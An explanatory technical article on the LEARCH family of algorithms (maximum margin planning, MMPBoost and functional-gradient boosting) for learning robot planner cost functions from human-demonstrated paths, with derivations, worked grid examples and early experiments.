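# Learning planner cost functions by functional gradient boosting: the LEARCH family

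## Planners, cost functions and learning from demonstrated paths

LEARCH (LEarning to seaRCH) is a family of machine-learning algorithms for robots that plan their paths. Such a robot searches for the lowest-cost path to its goal, and LEARCH learns the costs from paths that a person has demonstrated. Nathan Ratliff, David Silver, J. Andrew Bagnell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the family between 2006 and 2009 and tried it on off-road vehicles, a four-legged walking robot and a robot hand. The main account of the method is *Learning to Search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009).

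### A planner on a grid

In a simple case, a map is divided into square cells, and a robot can move from any cell to its eight neighbours. Each cell has a numerical cost. A planner is an algorithm, such as A* or Dijkstra's, that takes these costs, a start and a goal, and returns the path with the lowest total cost. It uses no other information about the terrain. If all cells cost the same, the planner returns the shortest path, whatever terrain it crosses. If grass costs five times as much as road, the planner returns a detour by road when it is less than five times as long as the direct path across the grass.

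Perception software turns laser scans, camera images or aerial photographs into a short list of numbers for each cell, called its feature vector. These numbers can include the cell's slope, its average colour and the density of laser returns at various heights. The cost function maps a feature vector to a single cost, and applying it to every cell of an environment gives that environment's cost map. Learning the cost function is more useful than learning a single cost map because the function also applies to any other terrain that the same sensors can describe.

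*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes how these parts run together on a moving vehicle. The robot drives a small part of the current plan, perception updates the features, the software recomputes the cost map and the planner runs again. The LEARCH papers use a somewhat more general setting. They attach features to steps (a cell together with a move out of it), and their mathematics covers Markov decision processes, in which a move has only some probability of ending where intended, but the plain grid is enough to follow the argument.

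### Setting costs by hand

A planner's cost function determines how many metres of road one metre of wet grass is worth. For years, engineers set these costs by guessing a formula, watching where the robot went and adjusting the formula. Ratliff and colleagues call the job "somewhat of a black art" because it takes a deep understanding of the features, the planner and the desired behaviour all at once. They estimate that it took an engineer several days per site for overhead maps. Costs for a vehicle's onboard sensors took longer, and Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006) mention weeks of field testing in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*. According to Bagnell, the costing code needed more changes and more engineering effort than any other part of the system, since each new sensor, refined feature or change in the planner forced somebody to retune or at least recheck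 it.

These estimates come from people who were proposing a replacement, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The underlying difficulty is still easy to believe, because an engineer edits costs but has to judge them by the paths they produce, and changing one cost can reroute a plan a kilometre away.

A person can usually show a good path much faster than they can write the formula that would produce it. One way to use such demonstrations is to train a classifier to predict the next move from nearby features, without a planner. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, tried this on a map built from helicopter laser scans. Their classifier predicted the next move correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the paths it produced were poor. One might expect this because, if errors were independent, 85 per cent accuracy would give only a 4 per cent chance of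 twenty correct moves in a row. A planner always returns a connected route to the goal, so it makes sense to keep the planner and learn its costs.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and the all-zero answer

Ordinary planning goes from costs to behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: given an expert's behaviour, find costs under which that behaviour is optimal. (Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Bagnell prefers the older name "inverse optimal control", since the way the robot moves is known and only the costs are missing.)

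Taken literally, the definition has a useless solution in which every cost is zero. All paths, including the expert's, then tie for lowest cost, so the requirement is met, but the planner may return any of them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) treat this degeneracy as a key issue, since a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. They proposed favouring reward functions that separate the expert's behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives.

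Another early remedy was to match features. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, and the planner's path accumulates the same total of each feature as the expert path, then the two paths cost the same whatever the weights are. Ratliff and colleagues object that on real problems almost no optimal policy matches the expert's totals exactly, and that the mixtures of policies which do match them can behave very differently from one another. (Maximum entropy methods later removed this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every path.)

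Maximum margin planning (MMP) aims only to find a cost function that makes the planner's path resemble the expert's, so it needs a measure of resemblance. It does not assume that the expert was minimising any cost.

### The loss field and the margin

The loss field assigns each cell a number for how bad it is to be there instead of on the expert path. The simplest version is 0 on the expert path and 1 everywhere else. Ratliff and colleagues usually smooth it, so that the loss rises gradually with distance from the path and a near miss counts as almost correct. The loss of a whole path is the sum of the losses of its cells.

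MMP then requires the expert path to have a lower cost than every other path, by at least that other path's loss. The required margin is small for a path one cell to the side and large for a path through a distant swamp. All-zero costs violate this requirement because they leave no margin between any paths.

There is one such requirement for each possible path, and the number of paths is enormous. But all the requirements hold if the hardest one does, and the planner can find the hardest one. The algorithm subtracts the loss field from the cost map, which gives places far from the expert path artificially low costs, and runs the planner on the result to get the loss-augmented path. If the reduced cost of this path is no lower than the cost of the expert path, then no path violates the margin.

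In its original form MMP uses a linear cost function, with one weight per feature. To write the objective down, describe a path by its visitation counts $\mu$, a vector recording how often the path passes through each cell (on a plain grid, 1 for a cell on the path and 0 for any other). Let $F_i$ be the table of feature vectors for the $i$th demonstration's map, with one column per cell, so that $F_i\mu$ adds up the features met along the path and $w^T F_i\mu$ is the path's cost under weights $w$. With expert path $\mu_i$, loss field $l_i$ and $N$ demonstrations, the objective to minimise is

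$$R(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w^T F_i\mu_i-\min_{\mu}\,(w^T F_i-l_i^T)\,\mu\Big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The objective is the cost of the expert path minus the cost of the loss-augmented path, averaged over the demonstrations, plus a penalty on large weights with strength $\lambda$. The penalty is needed because doubling all the weights doubles every gap in cost without changing any plan. Without it, a tiny advantage for the expert path could be scaled up to satisfy any margin.

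The bracket is never negative, because the expert path is one of the paths over which the minimum is taken. It is also at least $l_i^T\mu'$, the loss of the path $\mu'$ that the planner would return without augmentation, because $\mu'$ costs no more than the expert path and the minimum is at most $w^T F_i\mu'-l_i^T\mu'$. Reducing the bracket therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of the path that the planner returns in use.

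### Expert features minus planner features

MMP minimises an upper bound on the loss because the loss itself has no useful gradient. The loss stays constant until a small change in the weights switches the planner to a different path, and then it can jump. The MMP objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. For any fixed path, the expression inside the bracket is linear in $w$. The minus sign in front of the minimum makes it equivalent to a maximum over the negated expressions, which are also linear, and a maximum of linear functions is convex.

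A faceted bowl has edges where the slope is undefined. The subgradient method copes with them by accepting, at an edge, the slope of any facet that meets there. More formally, a subgradient of a function $h$ at $w$ is any vector $g$ with $h(w')\ge h(w)+g^T(w'-w)$ for every $w'$. For MMP it is

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(\mu_i-\mu_i^*)+\lambda w ,$$

where $\mu_i^*$ is the loss-augmented path. Apart from the penalty, this is the expert path's summed features minus the planner's. Each step moves the weights a little way against $g$, so features that the expert path meets more often become cheaper and features that the planner's path meets more often become dearer. (The 2006 MMP paper works with rewards, which reverses the signs. The boosting paper of the same year works with costs but prints the difference as planner minus expert, which does not agree with its own objective.)

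To illustrate the update, suppose the expert follows six cells of road instead of taking a shortcut across four cells of grass. One feature marks road and the other marks grass. Both weights start at 1, and we omit the penalty.

| | Road weight | Grass weight | Expert path | Shortcut | Shortcut after subtracting its loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| After a step of size 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
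| After a step of size 0.05 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

The expert's features are (6, 0) and the shortcut's are (0, 4), so the difference is (6, −4). After one step, the planner would choose the road, which costs 2.4, over the shortcut, which costs 5.6. Training continues because the discounted shortcut still costs 0.8 less than the expert path, and it stops only when the margin is met. If the second step had also been of size 0.1, the road weight would have fallen to −0.2. A* needs positive costs, so MMP must move such weights back into the permitted range after each step.

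The subgradient method is attractive because the planner does most of the computing. Each step needs one planner run per demonstration, and any fast planner will work. One can also write MMP as a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, but for realistic maps the program is often too large to solve. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, applied the same kind of subgradient update outside robotics, for example to reading handwritten words, where the prediction is a whole sequence of letters instead of a path.

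In the first experiments with MMP, the planner learned to follow roads in a separate region of the map from a single demonstrated path that kept to the road, and it learned to stay among the trees from a path that kept under cover. Those results are only pictures of a few routes, and a comparison on the laser data gives stronger evidence. A trainer who knew the planner well and had already seen MMP's cost maps labelled regions of the map as low, medium or high cost, and a regression learned costs from the labels. The resulting maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse on them than on MMP's, which suggests that judging costs by eye is a poor guide to the paths they will produce.

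### What a linear cost leaves to the designer

A weighted sum of features can only represent costs that are linear in those features. Suppose that on an aerial photograph the roads are mid-grey, the woods dark and the bare rock pale, and that brightness is the only feature. A linear cost either rises or falls steadily with brightness, so it can be lowest for the woods or the rock but never for the roads. Adding a feature that measures how far a cell's brightness is from road grey fixes this, but then the designer has solved the problem before the learning starts. Ratliff and colleagues considered linearity arguably the most restrictive assumption in MMP, and reported that choosing features well took substantial effort in practice, so engineers who no longer tuned costs had to tune features instead. Kernel methods, which use linear algorithms to learn nonlinear functions by comparing examples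 with one another, were a known alternative, but the same researchers found that they could be extremely demanding in memory and computation.

LEARCH builds its nonlinear cost function from simple parts called regressors. One kind is the regression tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about single features that ends in a fixed number. Two questions are enough to pick out a grey road, namely whether a cell is darker than road grey and, if not, whether it is paler. The three possible outcomes, or leaves, each have their own value, so the leaf for road grey can have the lowest. The trees in the early experiments had eight or ten leaves. Another kind of regressor is a small neural network, which gives a smoother function. Each hidden unit passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve, and the network outputs a weighted sum of the results. Two such curves, one falling as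 brightness increases and the other rising, leave a dip between them at the brightness of the road.

A single small tree is a crude cost function. Boosting combines many crude functions into a good one by repeatedly fitting a simple model to the current function's errors and adding a small multiple of that model to the total. In textbook regression, the errors are the differences between the predictions and the known answers. Nobody knows the right cost of a cell, so LEARCH derives its corrections from the differences between the demonstrated path and the planner's path. It does this through the functional gradient, which extends the subgradient step from a list of weights to a whole function.

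### From MMP to LEARCH

Ratliff and colleagues presented linear MMP at a machine-learning conference in July 2006. That December, Ratliff and colleagues followed with MMPBoost, which uses boosting to supply the linear method with new features. A version that boosts the logarithm of the cost, and so keeps every cost positive, was first tested in 2007. Silver, Bagnell and colleagues were using the approach for off-road navigation by 2008, and in 2009 *Learning to Search* derived the newer algorithm in full and grouped the variants as the LEARCH family. The name is easily confused with the "learning to search" methods of language processing, such as SEARN and LOLS, which train a policy for making the successive decisions of a search (such as which tag to give the next word) rather than learning the costs that a planner minimises.

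## How a planner's mistakes become a regression problem

LEARCH compares the planner's path with the expert's and turns the difference into training data for an ordinary regression program. For example, suppose a map has one feature, brightness, and three routes lead from the start to the goal. The expert path crosses six road cells of brightness 0.5. Rival A crosses four shrub cells of brightness 0.2, and rival B crosses four rock cells of brightness 0.8. Each cell off the expert path has a loss of 0.2, so each rival path has a loss of 0.8.

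No positive cost that is linear in brightness makes the expert path cheapest here, even if the formula includes a constant. Write $c(b)$ for the cost of a cell of brightness $b$. For the expert path to be at least as cheap as both rivals, we need

$$6\,c(0.5)\le 4\,c(0.2)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 6\,c(0.5)\le 4\,c(0.8).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $12\,c(0.5)\le 4\,(c(0.2)+c(0.8))$. If $c$ is a straight line, then $c(0.2)+c(0.8)=2\,c(0.5)$, because 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8, and the right-hand side is $8\,c(0.5)$. The inequality then holds only if the road cost $c(0.5)$ is zero or negative, which A* does not allow, so the cost function has to dip in the middle.

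### A separate cost for every brightness

A learner could find such a dip if it kept a table with a separate cost for every brightness. The table has far more entries than a linear cost has weights, but gradient descent works on it in the same way. It computes how the objective changes with each entry, then moves every entry a little in the direction that lowers the objective. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) takes this view of learning in general, treating a function's value at each point as a separate parameter.

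Reading one entry from a table is the same as taking the dot product of the table with a vector that has a 1 at that entry and 0 everywhere else. Brightness varies continuously, so the sum in the dot product becomes an integral and the vector becomes a Dirac delta $\delta_x$, an idealised spike that is zero except at $x$ and has a total area of 1:

$$c(x)=\langle \delta_x, c\rangle=\int \delta_x(x')\,c(x')\,dx' .$$

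The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies two functions point by point and adds up the results.

In ordinary calculus, the gradient of $a^Tw$ with respect to $w$ is $a$. By the same rule, the gradient of $c(x)$ with respect to the whole function $c$ is $\delta_x$. Changing the function at $x$ changes $c(x)$, and changing it anywhere else does not. If an objective $G[c]$ is a sum of terms that each depend on $c$ at a single point, the chain rule gives

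$$G[c]=\sum_k \phi_k(c(x_k)),\qquad \nabla G[c]=\sum_k \phi_k'(c(x_k))\,\delta_{x_k}.$$

Ratliff and colleagues call the spikes in this sum impulses. Each impulse is located at a feature vector, and its signed size measures how strongly the objective responds to the cost there.

A spike of infinite height and zero width is not strictly a function, so some readers may distrust this calculation. *Generalized Boosting Algorithms for Convex Optimization* (Grubb and Bagnell, 2011) defines the inner product as an average over only the sampled points. The gradient is then a list with one number per point, and the practical algorithm is the same.

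### The impulses in the MMP objective

Let $f_{ij}$ be the feature vector of cell $j$ on the $i$th demonstration's map, $l_{ij}$ the loss there, and $\mu_{ij}$ the number of times the expert path passes through it. In the linear MMP objective, the cost of a cell was $w^Tf_{ij}$. Replacing it with $c(f_{ij})$ gives

$$R[c]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_j c(f_{ij})\,\mu_{ij}-\min_{\mu}\sum_j\big(c(f_{ij})-l_{ij}\big)\mu_j\Big).$$

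The objective no longer includes a penalty on large weights, because stopping after a limited number of boosting rounds has a similar effect. The objective is still convex, for the same reason as in the linear case.

In the first sum, a cell that the expert path visits contributes $\mu_{ij}\,c(f_{ij})$, and the gradient of this term is $\mu_{ij}\,\delta_{f_{ij}}$. The second sum looks harder because of the minimum. But once the planner has returned the loss-augmented path, with visitation counts $\mu_{ij}^*$, that sum is linear as well, and its gradient has the same form. If several paths tie, any one of them gives a valid subgradient. The complete functional gradient is

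$$\nabla R[c]=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j\big(\mu_{ij}-\mu_{ij}^*\big)\,\delta_{f_{ij}} .$$

The loss field does not appear in this formula because it does not depend on $c$. It affects the gradient only through the path the planner returns.

As in linear MMP, the learner moves against the gradient. Here, that raises the cost at feature vectors on the loss-augmented path and lowers it at those on the expert path. If every cell in the example starts with a cost of 1, the expert path costs 6 and either rival costs 4, or 3.2 after subtracting its loss, so the objective is 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of A, the negative gradient has four upward impulses at brightness 0.2 and six downward impulses at 0.5. It has none at 0.8, because neither A nor the expert path crosses rock.

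Each impulse is placed at a cell's feature vector, which doesn't include the cell's location. Two cells with the same features therefore contribute impulses at the same point, even if they lie on different maps. A cell on both paths contributes two opposite impulses, which cancel. Impulses from two different cells also cancel if the cells have the same features and one is on each path. Suppose the expert walks round the south side of a pond across ten cells of grass, while the planner's path crosses ten identical cells on the north side. The two paths then have the same cost under every possible cost function, so the gradient is zero and the objective stays at the loss of the northern path. Boosting cannot separate the two routes without a feature that distinguishes them.

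### Why the impulses need a regressor

A learner could follow the impulses exactly by keeping a table of corrections. In the example, it would lower the cost at brightness 0.5, but a road cell of brightness 0.51 on the next map would keep its old cost. In *Imitation Learning for Locomotion and Manipulation*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Srinivasa avoid using the gradient directly because its delta functions tie it to the training examples. Friedman describes the same difficulty for any finite sample. Estimating a function between the sampled points requires using information from nearby points, and therefore assuming some smoothness.

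LEARCH gets this smoothness by approximating the negative gradient with one function $h$ from a fixed set of regressors $H$, such as all trees with two leaves. The boosting literature calls this step a projection. The regressor has a value at every feature vector, so adding it to the cost function also changes the cost of terrain that neither path crossed. The regressor seldom matches the negative gradient exactly, and the mismatch affects how fast training converges.

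Mason, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, choose the function that lowers the objective fastest. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of $h$ to the cost function changes the objective by about $\varepsilon\langle\nabla R[c],h\rangle$, so the best $h$ has the largest inner product with the negative gradient. For MMP this inner product is

$$\langle h,-\nabla R[c]\rangle=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_j\mu_{ij}^*\,h(f_{ij})-\sum_j\mu_{ij}\,h(f_{ij})\Big).$$

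For each demonstration, the inner product sums $h$ along the planner's path and subtracts its sum along the expert's path. The best regressor is the one that most increases the cost of the planner's path relative to the expert's. The size of $h$ needs a limit because doubling $h$ doubles the inner product without improving the direction. Weighted classification and weighted least squares limit it in different ways.

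### Weighted classification

The simplest limit is to allow only the values −1 and +1, which makes $h$ a classifier. List every visit by either path as a training example, with feature vector $x_k$, label $y_k$ and weight $\alpha_k$. The label is +1 for a visit by the loss-augmented path and −1 for a visit by the expert path. The weight is the visitation count. Up to the factor $1/N$, which does not affect the choice, the learner has to find

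$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\sum_k\alpha_k\,y_k\,h(x_k).$$

An example that $h$ classifies correctly adds $\alpha_k$ to this sum, and one it misclassifies subtracts $\alpha_k$. The sum therefore equals the total weight minus twice the misclassified weight, so maximising it minimises the weighted classification error. Any program that trains classifiers on weighted examples can do this. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues described this step as training a classifier on the labelled cells of the two paths and then using it to assign a value to every other cell on the maps.

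Mason and colleagues showed that the boosting algorithm AdaBoost is a special case of the same procedure. In AdaBoost the labels are fixed and only the weights change from round to round. In LEARCH the labels also change, because the planner produces a new path each round. A +1 label means that the planner went through that terrain during training, at the current costs. It doesn't mark that kind of terrain as permanently bad, and the same terrain can have more −1 labels than +1 labels in the next round.

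### Weighted least squares

Ratliff and colleagues also use a second projection, which they take from Friedman's work. It keeps the same examples but fits a regressor with any real output by weighted least squares:

$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in H}\sum_k\alpha_k\,(y_k-h(x_k))^2 .$$

Since $y_k^2=1$, expanding the square shows that this is equivalent to

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,y_k\,h(x_k)-\frac12\sum_k\alpha_k\,h(x_k)^2\Big).$$

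The first term is the inner product from the classification version, and the second penalizes large outputs. If $h$ can only be −1 or +1, the second term is constant, so the two projections give the same function.

They differ once $h$ can take other values. In a regression tree, the least-squares value of a leaf is $(P-E)/(P+E)$, where $P$ is the total weight of the planner's visits in that leaf and $E$ is the total weight of the expert's. A leaf with 30 planner visits and 10 expert visits, all equally weighted, gets +0.5, whereas a classifier would give it +1. The correction is therefore large on terrain that the planner clearly overuses and small on terrain that both paths use almost equally.

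The projections can also lead to different trees. Suppose a tree can split 20 planner visits and 20 expert visits in one of two places. The first split gives one leaf with 16 planner and 4 expert visits and another with 4 planner and 16 expert visits. The second gives one leaf with 20 planner and 8 expert visits and another with the remaining 12 expert visits. Both splits misclassify 8 visits, so they tie on classification error. Weighted least squares selects the second, with a squared error of about 22.9 against 25.6, because one of its leaves contains only expert visits.

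Linear regressors show a more practical difference. Let $h(x)=u^Tx$, and limit the length of $u$ to keep the inner product finite. The best $u$ then points along the planner's summed features minus the expert's, which is the direction of the ordinary linear MMP step. It depends on the units of the features. If an engineer records slope in per cent instead of as a fraction, the slope feature becomes 100 times larger, and so does its component in the step. Its effect on the cost, which is the product of the two, becomes 10,000 times larger relative to the other features. The least-squares solution is instead

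$$u=C^{-1}\sum_k\alpha_k\,y_k\,x_k,\qquad C=\sum_k\alpha_k\,x_k x_k^T .$$

The matrix $C$ measures how large the features are and how they vary together on the two paths, and its inverse removes the effect of the units. The slope weight becomes 100 times smaller and $h$ stays the same. Ratliff and colleagues describe this as a fix for the original linear method's sensitivity to feature scaling.

Friedman's own criterion is slightly different because it fits the values of the negative gradient directly, whereas LEARCH fits their signs and uses their sizes as weights. If a policy in a Markov decision process passes through a cell with probability 0.1, Friedman's target there is 0.1 with full weight, and the LEARCH target is 1 with a weight of 0.1. LEARCH gives no weight to cells that neither path visits, but Friedman's version would include them with a target of zero if the sample contained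 every cell on the map. In the first round of the example, the best two-leaf tree would then have a value of +1 on shrub and −0.6 on road and rock together.

Grubb and Bagnell put the inner-product and least-squares approaches into a common form. They divide the inner product by the length of $h$, so that only the direction of $h$ matters. If the set of regressors contains every multiple of each of its members, as the set of linear functions does, then the $h$ that maximises this ratio points in the same direction as the $h$ that minimises the squared distance to the gradient. This holds only if both calculations use the same measure of length. LEARCH weights its squared errors by visitation counts, so its solution can point in a different direction from an unweighted fit to the gradient.

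### One boosting round

A boosting round starts with the current cost function $c_t$, a step size $\alpha_t$ and the $N$ demonstrations. Each demonstration supplies the feature vectors of its map, a start, a goal, an expert path and a loss field. In the additive form of the algorithm, the round has six steps:

1. Apply $c_t$ to every feature vector on each map. The output is one cost map per demonstration.
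2. Subtract the loss field from each cost map. The output is a loss-augmented cost map.
3. Run the planner on each loss-augmented cost map. The output is a loss-augmented path with its visitation counts.
4. Record the feature vectors on both paths. Each visit by the loss-augmented path gives an example with label +1, and each visit by the expert path gives one with label −1. The output is a single data set for all $N$ demonstrations, weighted by visitation counts.
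5. Fit a regressor to this data set. The output is a function $h_t$ that is defined for every feature vector.
6. Add a multiple of the regressor to the cost function. The output is $c_{t+1}=c_t+\alpha_t h_t$, which the next round takes as its input.

The exponentiated version has almost the same steps but adds the regressor to the log-cost. In both versions, the planner takes costs and returns a path, and the regression program takes labelled feature vectors and returns a function. Because the two programs are separate, an engineer can replace either one without rewriting the other.

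Some problems do not even need a path planner. To choose the next foothold of a walking robot, Ratliff and colleagues simply scored all 961 candidate positions and took the best. Each demonstration then adds only two examples per round, one for the foothold that the human operator chose and one for the foothold that the program chose. (They learn scores to maximise, so their labels have the opposite signs.)

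The step size usually follows a schedule. Ratliff and colleagues often use $r/\sqrt{t+m}$ or $r/(t+m)$, where $t$ is the round number, $r$ sets the overall scale and a larger $m$ makes the early steps shrink more slowly. Friedman instead searches in each round for the multiple of $h_t$ that lowers the objective most. This search would take a lot of computation in LEARCH because the objective contains a minimum over paths, so every trial step size would need another planner run on every map.

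Mason and colleagues' general algorithm stops and returns the current sum if the inner product of the new function with the negative gradient is zero or negative, because a small step in that direction is then no longer guaranteed to improve the objective. In LEARCH this happens, for instance, when the loss-augmented path coincides with the expert path on every map, since all the labels then cancel.

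### The example, round by round

For the road, shrub and rock map, let each regressor be a tree with two leaves, which splits once on brightness. The step size is 0.2, and the planner breaks ties between A and B in favour of A. The table shows the costs of A and B with their loss of 0.8 already subtracted.

| | Shrub cost | Road cost | Rock cost | Expert path | A, less loss | B, less loss | Objective |
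|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| After round 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| After round 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| After round 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0 |

In round 1 the planner returns A. The data set contains four shrub examples labelled +1 and six road examples labelled −1. A tree that splits at brightness 0.35 separates them perfectly, predicting +1 below the split and −1 above it. Rock has brightness 0.8, so it gets the same −1 as road, and the cost of rock falls to 0.8 although the expert avoided it. A larger tree would not have prevented this, because the data contain no rock examples that would require a second split.

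The mistake limits how far the objective falls. The regressor raises the cost of each of A's four cells by 0.2 and lowers the cost of each of the expert's six cells by 0.2, which narrows the gap between the two paths by 2.0. If A were the only rival, the objective would fall from 2.8 to 0.8. It falls only to 2.4 because B has also become cheaper and now attains the minimum.

For the same reason, the planner returns B in round 2, and the rock cells enter the data with the label +1. The best tree now splits at 0.65, with +1 above and −1 below. The cost of rock returns to 1.0 and the cost of road falls to 0.6. Shrub loses the increase it gained in round 1 because it now shares a leaf with road. Over the two rounds, road received −1 twice, while shrub and rock each received one +1 and one −1. The sum of the two trees is therefore lowest in the middle, a shape that neither tree could produce alone.

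At these costs, the planner would already choose the expert path when deployed, since it costs 3.6 and each rival costs 4.0. But training continues because the gap is only 0.4 and the margin requires 0.8. A and B tie again, the planner returns A, and round 3 repeats the tree from round 1. Rock becomes cheaper again, but this time B still costs 3.2 against 2.4 for the expert path, a gap of exactly 0.8. The final costs of 1.2 for shrub and 0.8 for rock reflect the tie-breaking rule rather than any preference of the expert. If the planner had returned B in round 3, the two costs would be swapped.

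A single classifier trained on the first round's paths would have kept the mistake about rock. Boosting corrected it because the planner ran again on the new costs and took the route whose cost was now too low. Rerunning the planner produces examples of the terrain where the latest regressor generalised badly, at least when the error is large enough to change a path. If the cost of some terrain is wrong but no loss-augmented path crosses it, the error produces no new examples.

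The road cost fell in every round, and the additive update doesn't prevent it from reaching zero. With a step size of 0.5, the road cost would be 0 after two rounds, and with a larger step it would be negative. A practical version of the algorithm therefore has to keep the costs positive.

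## MMPBoost, the first boosted version

MMPBoost, which Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006, keeps MMP's linear cost function and uses boosting to add features to it. Each regressor is a classifier whose output becomes another feature of every cell, alongside features such as slope or colour. Linear MMP then refits the weights of all the features, old and new. The additive round in the previous section is simpler because it never revises a regressor's multiple after setting it.

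### Refitting all the weights

A round of MMPBoost has three steps:

1. Run linear MMP on the current features. The output is a set of weights, which gives a cost map for each demonstration.
2. Find the loss-augmented paths and train a classifier to separate their cells from the expert's, as in the additive round.
3. Apply the classifier to every cell of every training map, and append the results to the feature matrices.

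After $T$ rounds, the cost of a cell with original features $x$ is

$$c(x)=w^Tx+\sum_{k=1}^{T}v_k\,h_k(x),$$

where $h_k$ is the classifier from round $k$. Linear MMP sets both $w$ and the weights $v_k$, and it can change any of them in a later round.

The road, shrub and rock map shows what the refit adds. Suppose the original features are brightness and a constant, the lowest permitted cost is 0.4, and there is no penalty on large weights. Linear MMP can do no better than a flat map with a cost of 0.4 everywhere, since tilting the line in either direction makes one of the two rival paths cheaper. On the flat map the rivals tie. If the planner returns A, the classifier outputs +1 for shrub and −1 for road and, wrongly, for rock, as in the first additive round. But linear MMP can now combine this step with a sloping line:

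$$c(b)=\tfrac{2}{15}+\tfrac{4}{3}\,b+\tfrac{2}{5}\,h_1(b).$$

Road then costs 0.4, and shrub and rock cost 0.8 each. The expert path costs 2.4 and both rivals cost 3.2, so the gap is exactly the required margin. The slope has made up for the classifier's mistake about rock. The additive version needed three trees here, partly because it had no brightness term to adjust.

Ratliff and colleagues describe the method as reducing the problem of finding good features to simple classification. They credit Dietterich, Ashenfelter and Bulatov with the first use of boosting in structured prediction, in 2004, for conditional random fields. MMPBoost then applied boosting to maximum-margin structured prediction.

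### Positive costs and the extra loop

The linear fit in step 1 also keeps the costs positive. Every cell on the training maps must cost at least some small constant $\varepsilon$. After each subgradient step, the program looks for the cell that violates this requirement most. If that cell has features $f$, which now include the classifier outputs, the smallest change to the weights (written here as a single vector $w$) that raises its cost to $\varepsilon$ is

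$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\varepsilon-w^Tf}{\|f\|^2}\,f .$$

This correction also changes the cost of other cells and may push one of them below $\varepsilon$, so the program repeats the search. The program doesn't have to find the nearest permitted weights exactly, because the subgradient method only requires that a correction never move the weights further from any permitted weight vector. Each single-cell correction meets this condition.

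Such a correction is harder to make on a whole function, because raising the cost of one cell would mean fitting and adding another regressor, which would change the cost of other terrain too. Ratliff and colleagues therefore placed linear MMP inside the boosting loop. However, the requirement covers only cells on the training maps. A cell on a new map can still get a negative cost if its combination of features never occurred in training.

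By 2009, Ratliff and colleagues considered MMPBoost harder to implement than their newer algorithm and said it tended to converge more slowly. They gave no timings, but the nested loops are a likely reason. If the linear fit takes 50 steps, a round of MMPBoost needs about 50 planner runs per demonstration, whereas an additive round needs one. The engineer also has to choose step sizes and a stopping rule for the inner loop, write the projection, and store a feature matrix that grows every round. Exponentiated LEARCH, which boosts the log-cost, needs no inner loop, and by 2009 the researchers preferred it.

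### Roads in a grey photograph

Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on public overhead imagery. A person drew paths between pairs of points on a greyscale photograph, and an A* planner had to learn to reproduce them. Each cell had seven features: its brightness, its brightness in five copies of the image blurred with standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and a constant. The test region was similar terrain at a different location.

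These features are of little use to a linear cost function. Subtracting a heavily blurred copy from a lightly blurred one shows whether a cell is brighter or darker than its surroundings, but a linear cost that favours a pale track on dark ground must penalise a dark track on pale ground. The best cost map that linear MMP found was almost uniform, so the planner took the straight line between the endpoints.

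MMPBoost used regression trees with ten leaves. A tree can split cells by whether their brightness lies in a certain range, then split only the cells in that range by whether the wider neighbourhood is darker. The first feature MMPBoost learned was largely a road detector, although nobody had labelled any roads. On the test region, the planned paths followed the human ones well, and the loss was clearly lower than for linear MMP.

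Ratliff and colleagues reported, with some surprise, that MMPBoost also beat linear MMP with additional features that engineers had designed for this imagery. This was a fairer comparison than one against a method that can barely represent the problem. They did not give numbers for it, and the test covered a single held-out region. Still, the experiment supports the main claim about features, that the difference between two sets of paths is enough to train a useful image classifier.

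The paper's description of this experiment labels the expert's cells as positive examples, the reverse of the labelling in its algorithm. This slip is harmless in MMPBoost because linear MMP can give the new feature a negative weight.

### Ten metres at a time

The second experiment used data from a large off-road robot that an experienced operator had driven by remote control for several kilometres. The task was to learn to avoid obstacles that the overhead images did not show. For each cell near the vehicle, software computed features from laser scanners and from colour and near-infrared cameras.

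Here the demonstration did not directly show the path the operator intended. The operator usually walked behind the robot and to one side, could see things that its sensors could not, and knew the area. The plan could also change as new obstacles came into view. Ratliff and colleagues assumed that, at any moment, the operator intended the path the robot took over the next 10 metres. The operator had tried to react to unexpected obstacles, such as parked vehicles, at about that distance. For each moment they sampled from the log, the researchers stored the map within 10 metres of the robot and the path the robot then took to the map's edge.

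The goal may be far beyond the edge of a local map, so the planner could leave the map at any of a set of boundary points. It minimised the cost of reaching the boundary point plus the cost of travelling from there to the goal. The second cost came from a separate plan over the overhead map. Without it, the learner might have raised the cost of harmless ground because the operator was heading elsewhere.

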